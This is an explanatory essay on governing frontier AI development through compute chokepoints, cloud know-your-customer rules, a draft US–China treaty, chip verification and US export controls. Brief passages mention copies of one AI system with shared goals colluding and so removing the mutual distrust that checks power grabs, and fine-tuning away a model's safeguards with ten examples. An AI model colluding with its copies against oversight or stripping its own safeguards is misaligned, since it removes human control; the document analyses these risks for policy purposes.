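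Wide ownership could reduce the enmity between AI companies, which increases safety in the 2013 race model. An investor with shares in every leading company has less reason to care which one wins. But executives make the daily decisions, and they may still want their own company to be first. Bostrom accepts that the chance to buy shares would not persuade America's rivals to abandon their own AI projects at present, though it might make those projects less urgent. He notes that if one company refuses to build a harmful product, another may build it. Wide ownership would therefore still need a rule that applies to every company.

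### Does a single project move the conflict inside?

People who now compete through separate companies would still have disagreements if they worked for the same one. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, who returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In a single world project, a dispute of this kind could decide who controlled the most advanced AI.

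Cheating is easier to detect and punish inside a project than between projects, because managers can inspect every team's work, move chips from one team to another and dismiss anyone who ignores a safety rule. Also, no antitrust law forbids managers to slow their own company down.

But perhaps nobody could detect or punish cheating by the managers themselves. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and they knew little about it. Bostrom points out that Vice President Harry Truman did not find out about it until after President Roosevelt's death.

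Distrust among insiders has sometimes protected everyone else. *Superintelligence* gives the example of 100 people, 60 of whom could seize power from the other 40. Any of the 60 might hesitate, because 35 of them could then turn on the remaining 25. This protection could disappear if AI systems did most of the project's work, since copies of one system that shared the same goals would have no reason to fear each other.

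If several governments shared a project, a member could also use the project's discoveries in a secret project of its own. Other governments might not join. Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites, gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival system, Intersputnik.

Creating a joint project would also require a lot of coordination. The United States and China would have to close their own projects, agree on who would run the new one, and check that neither had kept another in secret. If they could do all this, they could probably agree on a common rule for separate projects, which would require each to give up less.

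A government could impose a single project on the companies in its country, but it could use the same power to impose a speed limit on all of them instead. The single project would be easier to police in one respect, because inspectors can recognise a forbidden project more easily than a permitted one that is going too fast. But a speed limit would leave several companies able to check each other, and would not require the government to trust one group of people with all the most advanced AI.

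## How could chip makers and cloud providers hold many developers to one rule?

A government that wants to limit the speed of many AI developers has to find them all and be able to stop any that disobey. Both may be easier than they sound, because every frontier developer needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make or rent out. A stage of supply is called a chokepoint when so few firms or states control it that they can deny an input to everyone who depends on it.

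### From lithography machine to rented chip

Making an AI chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name the Dutch company ASML as the only maker of EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

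Factories called foundries use these machines to make chips that other companies design. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It had 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC of China, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those figures cover all kinds of chips, so they probably understate TSMC's lead in AI chips.

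An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. SamMobile (2026) reported that SK Hynix had 50% of this market and Samsung 33% in the same quarter. The American company Micron is the other main supplier.

Sastry and colleagues put the share of data-centre graphics processors held by Nvidia, the best-known designer of AI chips, at over 90%, using figures from 2023 and earlier. That share excludes other AI chips, including those cloud companies design for themselves. According to Epoch AI, Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips. But competing designers often need the same factories. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom among the customers behind strong demand for advanced chip manufacturing, which TSMC leads.

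Finally, the chips have to be installed and run in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Google and Meta have frontier developers of their own, but OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

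### Why compute is easier to control than software

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can regulate AI through compute more easily than through data, algorithms or people:

- **It is detectable.** Frontier training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity of more than 100 megawatts in 2023.
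- **It is excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. An algorithm is much harder to withhold once someone has published it. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.
- **It is quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and multiply by their speed. Nobody can measure the talent of a research team in this way.
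- **Its supply is concentrated.** At several stages a regulator has to deal with only a few companies.

These advantages apply mainly to training. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less compute, so it is much harder to detect. A rule on chips could make it difficult for people who have downloaded an open-weight model such as Kimi to train a much better version, but it could hardly stop them from using the one they have. It would also miss small specialised models, some of which could already help design chemical or biological weapons.

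### Four jobs for a cloud provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that cloud providers could act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as banks help governments fight money laundering. They suggest that a provider would protect models from theft (securer), record who used how much compute (record keeper), check who its customers are and whether they are doing what they said they would (verifier), and cut off those who break the rules (enforcer).

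Providers already do much of this for business reasons. They keep records for billing and suspend customers who don't pay. Their security stops most opportunistic thieves, but Heim and colleagues think it is almost certainly too weak to stop hackers working for a government.

Verification is the hardest of the four. A provider can check a customer's identity and estimate how many operations its chips have performed. It can probably also recognise large-scale training from how the chips draw power and communicate. In one set of tests, software sorted AI workloads into ten types with 95% accuracy. At that rate, a provider classifying 1,000 large jobs would still get about 50 wrong, and the researchers had generated most of the test workloads themselves without trying to disguise them. A provider cannot currently find out what data a customer is training on, or whether the customer has run a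 required safety test, without looking at confidential code and data.

Another difficulty is that Google and Meta would have to report on themselves. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal use of its own chips. They also warn that a provider with close financial ties to a developer, as Microsoft has with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, has an unusually strong incentive to help the developer file false reports. They suggest remedies such as spot checks, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, and licences that a dishonest provider could lose.

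### One large order, step by step

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes an identity rule modelled on the one for banks. Suppose it applies to any customer that rents enough compute for 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Suppose also that a start-up asks a cloud provider for 20,000 chips for 90 days.

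1. **The provider calculates the size of the order.** If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, 20,000 of them can do at most 1.6 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. The real total will be lower, because chips rarely work at full speed, but the order is large enough for the rule to apply.
2. **It identifies the customer.** The start-up supplies its registration documents and the names of its directors and ultimate owners. The provider compares these with government registers and lists of banned organisations. If it is unclear where the start-up's money comes from, the provider asks for an explanation and may refuse the order.
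3. **It asks what the chips are for.** The start-up says that it will train a large model. If the law requires a licence or a safety plan for this, the start-up has to show it before it gets any chips.
4. **It watches how the start-up uses the chips.** Large-scale training usually keeps thousands of chips steadily busy while they exchange little data with the internet. The provider can see this without reading the start-up's code.
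5. **It responds to anything suspicious.** If a customer said it would only run existing models but its chips behave as if they were training one, the provider can ask for an explanation, report the customer or shut off its access.

The obvious way around the rule is to split the order. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers started making several smaller ones. The start-up could similarly place ten orders of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations with ten providers. Each order would be well below the threshold, although the start-up would use its chips less efficiently because they would be in ten different places.

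Providers could catch this by comparing their customers' orders, but they are competitors, and antitrust law may restrict what they tell each other. Egan and Heim therefore want the US government to publish guidance on what providers may share.

Providers also need a reason to enforce the rule against paying customers. Regulators did not enforce the American bank-reporting law in its first years, from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

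### Why the number of developers matters less

Suppose a developer gains *G* by breaking the rule. If its supplier detects this, which happens with probability *p*, the developer loses its compute, which is worth *L* to it. It does better to comply when

*pL* > *G*.

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 50, any chance of detection above 20% is enough. The formula does not include the number of developers, so this threshold is the same for 3 developers as for 300.

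This is the same calculation as for the fine in the prisoner's dilemma, except that a supplier detects and punishes violations. Developers don't need to watch or retaliate against each other, or believe each other's promises. If 300 developers all rent their chips, the providers have only 300 customers to check, compared with 44,850 pairs to watch if the developers had to monitor one another.

The number of developers can still matter, partly because monitoring more of them costs more. Suppose a regulator can carry out 60 thorough audits a year, each of which is certain to expose any cheating. With 3 developers, it can audit each of them 20 times. With 300, each has a 20% chance of being audited, which is right at the point where cheating starts to pay. With 600, the chance falls to 10% and cheating pays, unless the regulator hires more auditors. A high compute threshold helps because it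 excludes most customers. American financial institutions spent about $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, but Egan and Heim expect their rule to affect only a small number of cloud customers.

The gain from cheating may also grow with the number of developers. Suppose developers are competing for a prize worth 12. If they all comply, each has an equal chance of winning, but a lone cheat is certain to win. With 3 developers, cheating raises a developer's expected prize from 4 to 12, a gain of 8. With 300, the gain is almost 12. If the compute a cheat would lose is still worth 50, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 16% to about 24%. It can't exceed 24% however many developers join, because nobody can gain more than the whole prize.

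A larger problem is that some developers may cheat even when it isn't in their interest, out of overconfidence or conviction. Suppose each developer independently has a 1% chance of being one of them. If the supplier detects 20% of cheating, the chance that at least one developer cheats and gets away with it is 2.4% with 3 developers and 91% with 300. Reducing the risk with 300 developers to about 3% would require detecting 99% of cheating. A detection rate high enough to deter sensible developers may therefore be far too low to stop the others.

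Losing compute would hurt some developers more than others. It could ruin an established company with millions of customers. A start-up with no other business might lose only 20 instead of 50, and the chance of detection would then have to be above 50% to deter it. A supplier also has less leverage if it discovers the violation only after training has finished, because running the model takes fewer chips than training it did. Suppliers therefore have a good reason to check large orders before the chips start work.

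### Whose consent the rule needs

A developer needs something from every stage of the supply chain, so the suppliers at any one stage can eventually stop it if all those able to serve it refuse. Only one company supplies EUV machines, so its refusal is enough at that stage, but clouds are largely interchangeable, so all the cloud providers have to refuse.

| Stage | Who would have to refuse | When a developer would notice |
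|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | After years, since existing machines keep working |
| Advanced manufacturing | TSMC and any rival able to replace it | When it next needs new chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | When it next needs new chips |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and others | When it next needs new chips |
| Cloud computing | Every provider with enough chips | At once |

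The stages that need the fewest parties to agree are also the slowest to have an effect and the least precise. ASML cannot tell which of the chips made with its machines will go into a forbidden training run, and as Egan and Heim point out, nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. A cloud provider can cut off one customer in minutes and restore its access the next day, but cutting off a customer achieves little if another provider will accept it.

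Memory is somewhere in between. When technical problems delayed SK Hynix's newest memory chips in 2026, Samsung gained ground, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). Samsung could probably also have taken the order if SK Hynix had refused to supply a customer on principle. The number of suppliers may also grow. China's CXMT is not a main supplier of high-bandwidth memory, but its share of the wider market for working memory rose from 4% to 10% in a year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

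New suppliers appear most easily in cloud computing. CoreWeave went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly cloud revenue in two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so a developer refused by all three could still try the companies that took the other third. If ten providers are each 95% likely to enforce the rule, the chance that all ten will is only 60%, the same as for ten developers keeping their word.

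Chokepoints therefore shift the coordination problem from one small group, the developers, to another, the suppliers. Each supplier can profit by serving a customer that the others have turned away. This is still an improvement if a supplier has less to gain from cheating than a developer has. An independent cloud provider that breaks the rule earns some extra rent, while a developer that breaks it might win the race. The advantage mostly disappears if the cloud provider owns part of the developer or is also in the race.

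Google's position is particularly awkward because it rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with its own. If Google decided whether Anthropic was following the rule, Anthropic could reasonably suspect Google's motives. It would be better if a government wrote the rule and heard appeals, and Google only carried it out.

Governments have to consent too, because they can order the companies on their territory to sell or not to sell. The most important here are the governments of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The United States has already used its position to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. But once Chinese developers can get enough chips at home, a rule that binds them will need China's agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol needed the agreement of countries that could make their own CFCs.

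### A draft agreement between the United States and China

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than people would probably wipe out humanity, published a full draft of such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China jointly lead a council that halts the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades, and that they persuade or press nearly every other country to join.

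Including everyone would allow a longer pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could stop alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The draft has three main limits on training:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. This is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much.
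- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring. Smaller training runs need neither.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power, outside a monitored site. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit.) Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The last limit is so low because chips in different places can work together. If an H100 does 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, even at full speed. A hundred secret sites with 16 chips each could reach it in about a week if they could share the work perfectly over the internet. They can't yet, but start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across several continents. A single unmonitored site with 16 chips could also reach 10²² operations in about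 a week, which is enough for some training that is supposed to need approval.

Limiting chips is not enough for a halt that lasts decades, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of compute. The draft therefore also bans some research into AI algorithms, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to discover violations. Far more people would have to obey this ban than there are chip makers, so it would bring back many of the difficulties of coordinating a large group.

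Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead in AI and many of the benefits of better models, and could help authoritarian governments. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### How inspectors would check

To enforce the draft's limits, the members would have to find existing chips, track new ones and check what each large group of chips is doing.

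Finding existing chips would involve sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, intelligence work and surprise inspections. Tracking new chips is easier because inspectors could start at a few factories. An earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to spot and can be small if several are used together.

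Once inspectors know where the chips are, they could keep track of them with low-tech methods, such as visiting a data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in.

Checking what the chips do is harder. Inspectors could try to account for the chips' time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes only about 280,000 chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for about 96% of the chips' time to rule out a forbidden run of that size in that month alone. They might repeat a sample of the declared work in another data centre and compare the results, but both sides would need to trust that data centre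 not to leak their secrets.

Another approach is to make forbidden training impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but restrict their connection to anything outside the group. The group could still serve users but could not efficiently join a much larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access to the chips but only minor changes to existing technology.

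### What exists and what is still a proposal

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 methods for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on compute, and rated how close each is to being usable. These are some of them:

| Method | Purpose | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Show who used how many chips | Usable now |
| Physical inspection | Confirm that declared chips are in place | Usable now |
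| Identity checks on cloud customers | Show who is behind an order | Near-term |
| Timed signals between a chip and known servers | Show roughly where the chip is | Near-term |
| Counters that record a chip's operations | Reveal training above a limit | Needs research and development |
| Verifiable logs of a training run | Prove how a developer trained a model | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches inside chips | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research and development |
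| Joint approval by several parties | Prevent a training run unless all of them sign | Speculative |

Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 km away. One estimate that Ansari cites is that setting up and running a system of these timed signals for several years would cost less than $1 million. But someone who extracted the secret key that identifies a chip could answer in the chip's place from somewhere else.

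Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are generally the least developed. A national regulator can demand records from companies and punish those that lie, but governments that distrust each other need evidence that a rival in possession of the chips cannot easily fake. Existing laws with compute thresholds don't provide such evidence. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but relies on those developers to report the figure.

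Protection against tampering does not have to be perfect. Ansari argues that a government might be able to alter a few chips in a specialised laboratory, but could hardly alter thousands one by one. It may be enough for tampering to leave traces that an inspector can find later. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

The more ambitious methods will also take time. Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms inside chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread as companies replace their old chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one design, a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip and monitors it. They think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, which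 would avoid much of the wait for replacements.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* focuses more on what is already possible. In it, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combine eleven methods into a "Compute Pause Button" that could stop large training runs around the world. They argue that credible methods exist but concede that some, particularly those that require changes to chips, are not ready to use. On Ansari's ratings, a government could build a domestic version largely from billing records, identity checks and the power to cut off customers. An international version would depend for several years on countries letting each other's inspectors into their data centres.

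Countries that import chips may also refuse to buy any that a foreign government can switch off. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown might reassure them, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. If importing countries make their own chips instead, the supply chain will become less concentrated, perhaps before the shutdown mechanisms are widespread enough to use.

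## How well do controls on chips and cloud computing hold in practice?

Since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep the best AI chips away from Chinese companies. This policy is the largest test so far of whether a few suppliers can hold developers back, but its purpose is national advantage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the aim as restricting technology that could modernise China's armed forces. The results can therefore show whether governments can make suppliers refuse customers, but they aren't evidence that anyone can agree on safety.

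The purpose of the controls also affects how well they work. Under a safety rule, a developer keeps its chips as long as it complies. But a Chinese company can't get the best chips by complying with the controls, so it loses little by evading them and has good reason to look for other suppliers. Developers might be less likely to evade a safety rule enforced through the same suppliers, at least if they wanted the rule.

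### Four years of rules and reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has tightened and loosened the controls by turns.

| Date | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for sending the best AI chips and chipmaking tools to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Lower limits, and licences for companies based in China wherever they buy | Tighter |
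| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Checks by chip factories on who designed a chip, and a plan for licences worldwide | Tighter |
| April to August 2025 | A block on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, and then its removal | Tighter, then looser |
| May 2025 | An end to the plan for worldwide licences | Looser |
| November 2025 | A one-year suspension of a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies | Looser |
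| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip, instead of presumed refusal | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent many chips to Chinese companies, and for exports to five more countries | Tighter |

The worldwide plan, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came closest to a supply rule that could serve safety. It would have made large groups of chips available to buyers and countries "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Industry and allied governments protested, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The United States therefore has almost no experience in offering chips in return for good conduct, though it has refused them by nationality for four years.

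The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) requires H200 exporters to certify that American buyers have enough of the chips, that the recipient has adequate security and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. These conditions protect American supply and secrets, but none concerns how safely the buyer develops AI.

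The United States used both negotiation and pressure to get its allies to adopt similar controls. Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own exports of chipmaking tools in 2023. The United States also claims authority over many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, so a Taiwanese or Dutch company that ignores its rules risks losing American parts and software. A pending bill, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment.

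The countries that host data centres had less say. The November rule added Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to the list of destinations that require a licence. Singapore's ministries responded that they were studying the details (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). A few days earlier, Malaysia had said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026).

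### How much have the controls held Chinese developers back?

The controls have coincided with a large gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates, as the last section noted, that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about a fourteenth of what five American companies owned. The founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

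The gap in capability is much smaller. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December 2026. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just within the 2022 limits and could sell legally until BIS tightened the limits a year later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) takes R1 as proof that export controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models from emerging.

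Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls. Moonshot might have caught up completely. A follower that can study published methods and copy from better models needs less compute than a leader, so the controls could be hurting Chinese developers a good deal even though the lag is small. They probably do the most harm to developers' ability to serve customers and run many experiments at once, which a ranking of models doesn't measure. But a safety pause has to stop followers from catching up, and for that purpose a three-month lag is a weak result after four years of restrictions.

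### How many chips do smugglers move?

Estimates of chip smuggling are very rough. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many H100s in one place, working at 40% of full speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks, but the smuggled chips went to many buyers and some were less powerful than H100s.

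Prosecutions reveal more about how chips are smuggled than about how many are. Gomes cites a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, that is roughly 5,000 chips. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a $2.5 billion case from the same month with three defendants. That sum would buy about 80,000 H100s, or fewer if it includes the other parts of the servers.

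A company can also obtain chips without hiding any shipments. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, drawing on reporting by the New York Times. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS tightened the rules on Chinese companies abroad, Megaspeed's owner transferred it to a new company in Singapore. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, although it had no customers or experience. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed up the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on chips. Its suppliers needed no licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

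Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. McGuire points out that the controls do not forbid sales to Chinese companies inside the United States. Although Nvidia is the dominant chip designer, its refusal to sell achieved little because it had no control over resale.

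Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China (NPR, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*).

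Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and Huang gave no figure. McGuire considers that number the most important thing the hearings failed to establish. Not knowing it is a serious problem for a rule that restricts chip supply, because an inspector who doesn't know how many chips are missing can't tell whether someone could be training a forbidden model with them.

### Rules on renting and tracking chips

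Until late 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The November rule partly closes this gap. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds together the totals of data centres that operate as one. Data centres already over the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

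At full speed, 760 H100s could perform the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about two months, but would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶. The rule therefore limits frontier training but still allows a Chinese company to rent enough computing power to train a model like R1, which surprised the world in January 2025. A company could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. It could not easily train one large model across them, but it could use them to run models for customers.

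To follow the rule, data centres must find out where their customers' ultimate owners are based. The January rule also requires Chinese buyers of the H200 to check their own users, including those who rent the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). These are identity checks for one group of countries, and they fall well short of the scheme Egan and Heim proposed. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify all their foreign customers and report large training runs, but it had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office. The proposal would have exempted American customers.

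Tracking the chips themselves depends on Congress. Three bills are close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department make companies track the advanced AI chips they export, or monitor inventories of them.
- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block other licences.
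- **The MATCH Act** would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools.

Scott approved adding them on 3 December, and McGuire expects them to pass by the end of the year. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) announced in May that the Senate had passed a separate bill that would reward whistleblowers who report smuggling.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could exploit the mechanism that reports a chip's location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replies that chips already report their temperature and power use, so reporting location would require little technical change. It also objects to the industry's demand that the technology first be proven at global scale, since that would require deploying it. The security concern is a good reason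 to keep location tracking separate from any power to switch chips off, because a false location report is much less harmful than a false shutdown.

### Five ways around a limit on compute

BIS cannot recall exported chips, but their share of the world's compute shrinks as newer chips are added. If China's compute, 5% of the world total, stopped growing while the rest of the world doubled its compute every year, China's share would fall to about 2.6% in one year and 1.3% in two. This helps a country that wants to stay ahead, but it does little for a safety rule that forbids models above a fixed level, because the old chips can still do as many calculations as before.

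**Chinese production.** China's output of AI chips is growing quickly from a low base. A Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, more than the official's maximum, but the 2026 plan would be a large increase from either figure. China still has no EUV machines and depends on older lithography tools from ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The MATCH Act would reduce those sales, though Chinese factories could keep using the machines they have.

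**More efficient training.** Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and 10²⁴, the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about four and a half. R1 suggests that the trend continued into 2025, and AI systems that help with research could speed it up. As training became more efficient, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold and would gradually regulate more small developers.

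**Distillation**, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is probably the fastest route, and chip controls hardly affect it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three but is also best able to see the traffic. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), training a model with 32 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 3 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is below even the level at which the draft treaty would require monitoring. The developer still needs a capable model to start from. Only the companies that sell access to the stronger model can stop the copying.

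**Published weights.** Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run compressed versions of some on ordinary computers. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Removing a model's safeguards can take so little compute that no plausible rule on compute would catch it. In an experiment that Gomes cites, ten training examples and less than $0.20 were enough.

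The last two routes matter most for misuse and for developers trying to catch up. A developer that wants to surpass the best existing model cannot do so by copying and still needs large amounts of compute, so a supply rule remains a serious option for the frontier.

### Would suppliers enforce a rule against their own interests?

Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, whoever ends up with it. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China, but it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in its last quarter, Faisal reports. In 2025 it lobbied successfully against an earlier bill to restrict exports. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million on the effort "and now you're saying you're for it". *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD were still trying to soften the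 new bills in September 2026.

Scrutiny seems to have changed Nvidia's behaviour. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors for government audits. It could apparently have required this earlier. McGuire concludes from this that leaving enforcement to private companies is risky.

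Cloud providers have a different conflict of interest, because some own part of the developers they would have to police. After OpenAI reorganised in 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, and Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic. Suppose a developer would gain 10 by breaking a rule, and its cloud provider would earn an extra 1 in rent by not enforcing it but lose 20 if caught. An independent provider would be better off enforcing the rule if the chance of getting caught was above 5%. A provider that owned 27% of the developer would gain 3.7 by not enforcing it (1 in rent and 2.7 from its stake), which raises the threshold to 18.5%. A company that trained the model in its own data centres would gain the whole 10, so the threshold would be 50%. Regulators could therefore set higher penalties for providers with a stake in a developer, or audit them more often.

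Developers that design their own chips don't need Nvidia's, but they usually still depend on the same chip factories and memory makers. Google already designs its own chips, and OpenAI announced a plan in 2025 to do so with Broadcom. If more developers follow, controls on chip designers will become less effective, and controls on TSMC and the memory makers will matter more.

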